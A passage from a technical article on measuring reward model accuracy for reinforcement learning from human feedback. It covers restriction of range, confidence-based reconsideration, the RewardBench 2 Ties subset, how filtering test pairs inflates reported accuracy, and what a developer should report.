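Some of this drop comes from restriction of range. If a reward model's errors have the same standard deviation as the true quality of the outputs, its scores have a correlation of 0.71 with true quality. Among outputs whose true quality has half that standard deviation, the correlation is 0.45, although the errors are the same size. The ratings are also imprecise. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, an average of 25 is uncertain by about 0.2 points, which may be as large as the differences that remain. The smallest group of disputed outputs had only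 15 outputs, 2% of the 750. The study is good evidence that reward model scores are less useful for choosing between similar outputs, but not that the models make larger errors on them.

### Accuracy and the model's own confidence

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, grouped pairs by the reward model's confidence instead of by human ratings. They used a language model that reads two outputs and answers A or B. Its confidence is the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers:

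$$c = |\log P(A) - \log P(B)|$$

For a Bradley-Terry reward model, confidence is the size of the score difference. On general, coding and math pairs, accuracy rose steadily with confidence, and errors were concentrated among the least confident answers.

Low confidence can mean that the outputs are close or that the model has missed a real difference. Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence for the second explanation. They trained the model to write a short comparison after its first answer and then answer again.

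| Test | First answer | Always reconsiders | Reconsiders when confidence is below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.5% | 92.8% | 92.4% |
| RM-Bench | 74.8% | 84.2% | 81.9% |
| JudgeBench | 65.2% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

The test labels stayed the same, so the first answers must have been below the accuracy ceiling, by at least 9 points on RM-Bench. But a second look doesn't always help. A version with only supervised training gained 1.3 points on JudgeBench and nothing on the other two tests.

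A reward model's confidence is useful for deciding which pairs need another look, but not for dividing a test set into easy and hard pairs when comparing models. Each model would be confident about different pairs, so the groups wouldn't match. Tests of reward models on MultiPref also found that confidence doesn't reliably indicate where people disagree.

### The RewardBench 2 ties test

Accuracy on pairs with a winner doesn't measure whether a reward model treats equally good outputs as equal. Malik and colleagues therefore included a section called Ties in their benchmark, with 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". They wrote the prompts with some help from AI models, generated correct and incorrect answers by giving models different instructions, and checked them by hand. Some prompts have more than 20 answers, according to a copy of the benchmark's instructions on Ecosyste.ms,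 and the reward model scores each answer separately.

The Ties score is a weighted combination of two checks. The first is whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and the second is whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Suppose three reward models score the seven colors of the rainbow and some wrong answers, of which "brown" scores highest.

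| | Scores of correct answers | Score of "brown" | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4.0 to 4.6 | 1.5 | Pass | Pass |
| Model 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 | 1.5 | Pass | Fail |
| Model 3 | 1.0 to 6.0 | 1.5 | Fail | Fail |

If all three models give "red" the highest score, they all rank it above "brown", so a test with only that pair couldn't distinguish them.

The difference matters in reinforcement learning. In the standard theory, with a drift penalty of weight 1, training multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r}$, where *r* is its score. Suppose the policy initially gives every answer equally often, and "indigo" is the lowest-scoring color. Training against model 2 makes "red" 55 times as likely as "indigo", but "indigo" only 1.6 times as likely as "brown", so the policy mostly learns an arbitrary preference for red. Training against model 1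 makes "red" 1.8 times as likely as "indigo", and "indigo" 12 times as likely as "brown".

A good reward model should give equally correct answers similar scores, so that the policy learns to be correct without losing variety. The scores don't have to be identical, since people may slightly prefer some correct answers over others.

Malik and colleagues published scores for leading reward models and AI judges in 2025, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives scores for some very small reward models.

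| Model | All of RewardBench 2 | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, 70 billion parameters (AI judge) | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Malik and colleagues' reward model, 70 billion | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (AI judge) | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4 billion | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (AI judge) | 75.4 | 67.2 |
| Ordinary reward model, 1.7 billion | 28.7 | 6.1 |
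| Ordinary reward model, 0.6 billion | 22.4 | 5.5 |

The best model overall was not the best on Ties. The smallest models scored very low partly because the first check is hard to pass by luck. With seven correct and seven incorrect answers, random scores would rank all the correct ones above all the incorrect ones about once in 3,400 attempts.

Training data made a large difference too. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two datasets. The best one scored 62.4 on Ties with the first dataset, 56.0 with the second and 87.6 with both. Ties has only 102 prompts, so scores have a margin of error of up to about 10 points, but combining the datasets raised the score by at least 25 points.

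There is less evidence that a high Ties score leads to better outputs. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 outputs on tests of math, coding, knowledge and other skills. The models' results correlated at 0.87 with their overall RewardBench 2 scores, but less strongly with their Ties scores. Malik and colleagues point out that these tests don't directly involve choosing among equally valid answers. In a video experiment by Lian and colleagues, training on ties hardly changed accuracy but improved the policy, which suggests that handling ties well can still matter.

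Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak model to write the 16 outputs. When they tried stronger ones, so many outputs were correct that it made little difference which one a reward model chose, and the results were no longer a useful measure of the reward models. A developer with a strong policy will have the same problem if every test prompt has a simple right answer.

### How filtering raises reported accuracy

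Removing close pairs from a test set raises a reward model's measured accuracy. The table shows the effect of applying two filters to the later batch from the Llama 2 example.

| Pairs in the test | Share of pairs left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 61.7% |
| All except "negligibly better or unsure" | 60% | 66.4% |
| Only "better" and "significantly better" | 30% | 71.9% |

A developer could report a gain of 10 points by dropping close pairs from the test set, without changing the reward model. Anthropic's researchers left pairs with the weakest stated preference out of their data, while Llama 2's average includes them, so the two projects' accuracies are not comparable.

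Keeping only unanimous labels has a similar effect. If three raters label each pair and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three agree, a perfect reward model's accuracy rises from 88% to almost 100% for a quality gap of 2, and from 55% to 65% for a gap of 0.2. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the filter removes most of the closest pairs. Using the majority label for every pair would reduce label noise without changing which pairs are in the test.

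Filtering test pairs by the reward model's own confidence is the most misleading choice, because it removes the pairs the model is most likely to get wrong.

Some pairs do not belong in the test set. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found six questionable items in the safety section of RewardBench 2. In one, the output marked as correct refuses to write a *Game of Thrones* script on copyright grounds, while a rejected output supplies a harmless outline. Correcting that label makes the test more accurate. In another, both outputs give a reasonable recipe for Big Mac sauce, so the item is a tie. A developer who makes such changes should also run the old reward model on the corrected test, so that it can be compared fairly with the new one.

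### What to report

A useful report shows whether accuracy changed because of the reward model, the pairs or the raters. Suppose a developer tests the same reward model on an old test set and a new one from the latest policy, each with 3,000 pairs. Three raters judge every pair. One rater's stated strength of preference decides which group the pair belongs to, and the other two supply the labels.

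| Test set and stated strength | Share of pairs | Two raters agree | Accuracy ceiling | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, much better | 40% | 78% | 78% to 87% | 84% |
| Old, better | 35% | 62% | 62% to 74% | 70% |
| Old, slightly better | 25% | 57% | 57% to 69% | 60% |
| Fresh, much better | 15% | 78% | 78% to 87% | 83% |
| Fresh, better | 30% | 62% | 62% to 74% | 69% |
| Fresh, slightly better | 55% | 57% | 57% to 69% | 51% |

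The ceiling on accuracy is a range because we can't tell from the agreement rate how much difficulty varies within a group, as in the earlier calculation for the InstructGPT raters. The lower end of the range is the agreement rate, so a reward model can improve if its accuracy is clearly below the rate at which raters agree on the same pairs.

Overall accuracy is 73% on the old set and 61% on the fresh one. To see how much of the difference comes from the mix of pairs, the developer can weight the fresh set's accuracy in each group by that group's share of the old set, which gives an average of 70%. About 9 of the 12 points therefore come from the larger share of close pairs, and 3 from lower accuracy within the groups.

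About three quarters of that 3-point drop comes from the closest fresh pairs. Raters agree on these as often as on the closest old pairs, but the reward model's accuracy is 51%, down from 60% on the closest old pairs and at least 6 points below the ceiling. People can still see differences that the model misses, so the developer should train it on more close pairs from the latest policy. If raters had agreed on only 51% of these pairs, the same accuracy would not have been evidence of a fault in the model.

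The report should give the number of pairs in each group, because figures from small groups are less certain. Here the fresh group with the closest pairs has 1,650 pairs and a margin of error of about 2.4 points, while the one with the clearest differences has 450 pairs and a margin of about 3.5 points.

The old test set must stay unchanged, including its filters and labels, but it becomes less trustworthy the more often developers use it to choose between models. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own models. They suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the older test. Keeping part of the old set hidden until the final comparison reduces this risk.

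The developer needs to state how ties are scored, since a reward model almost never gives two outputs exactly the same score. Suppose 20% of test pairs are ties and the model picks the right winner in 70% of the others. Its accuracy is 70% if the developer leaves out the ties, 66% if each tie earns half credit, and 56% if every tie counts as an error. The developer can instead count a tie as correct when the score difference is below a threshold, but should set the threshold on separate data.

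Published results on ties also use different scoring rules. *VERA* (2026) tests AI judges on the Ties prompts by having them select an answer, and warns that the results can't be compared with the published scores, which account for score differences. Stanford AIMS Lab's database page, *RewardBench 2*, gives partial credit for ties, which affect about 2% of its entries.

Whatever the rule for counting ties, the developer should report accuracy separately for pairs with a winner, along with the share of ties and the typical score difference between tied outputs. If that difference is nearly as large as it is for clear wins, the reward model is ranking outputs that people consider equal, and the policy will learn those rankings too.
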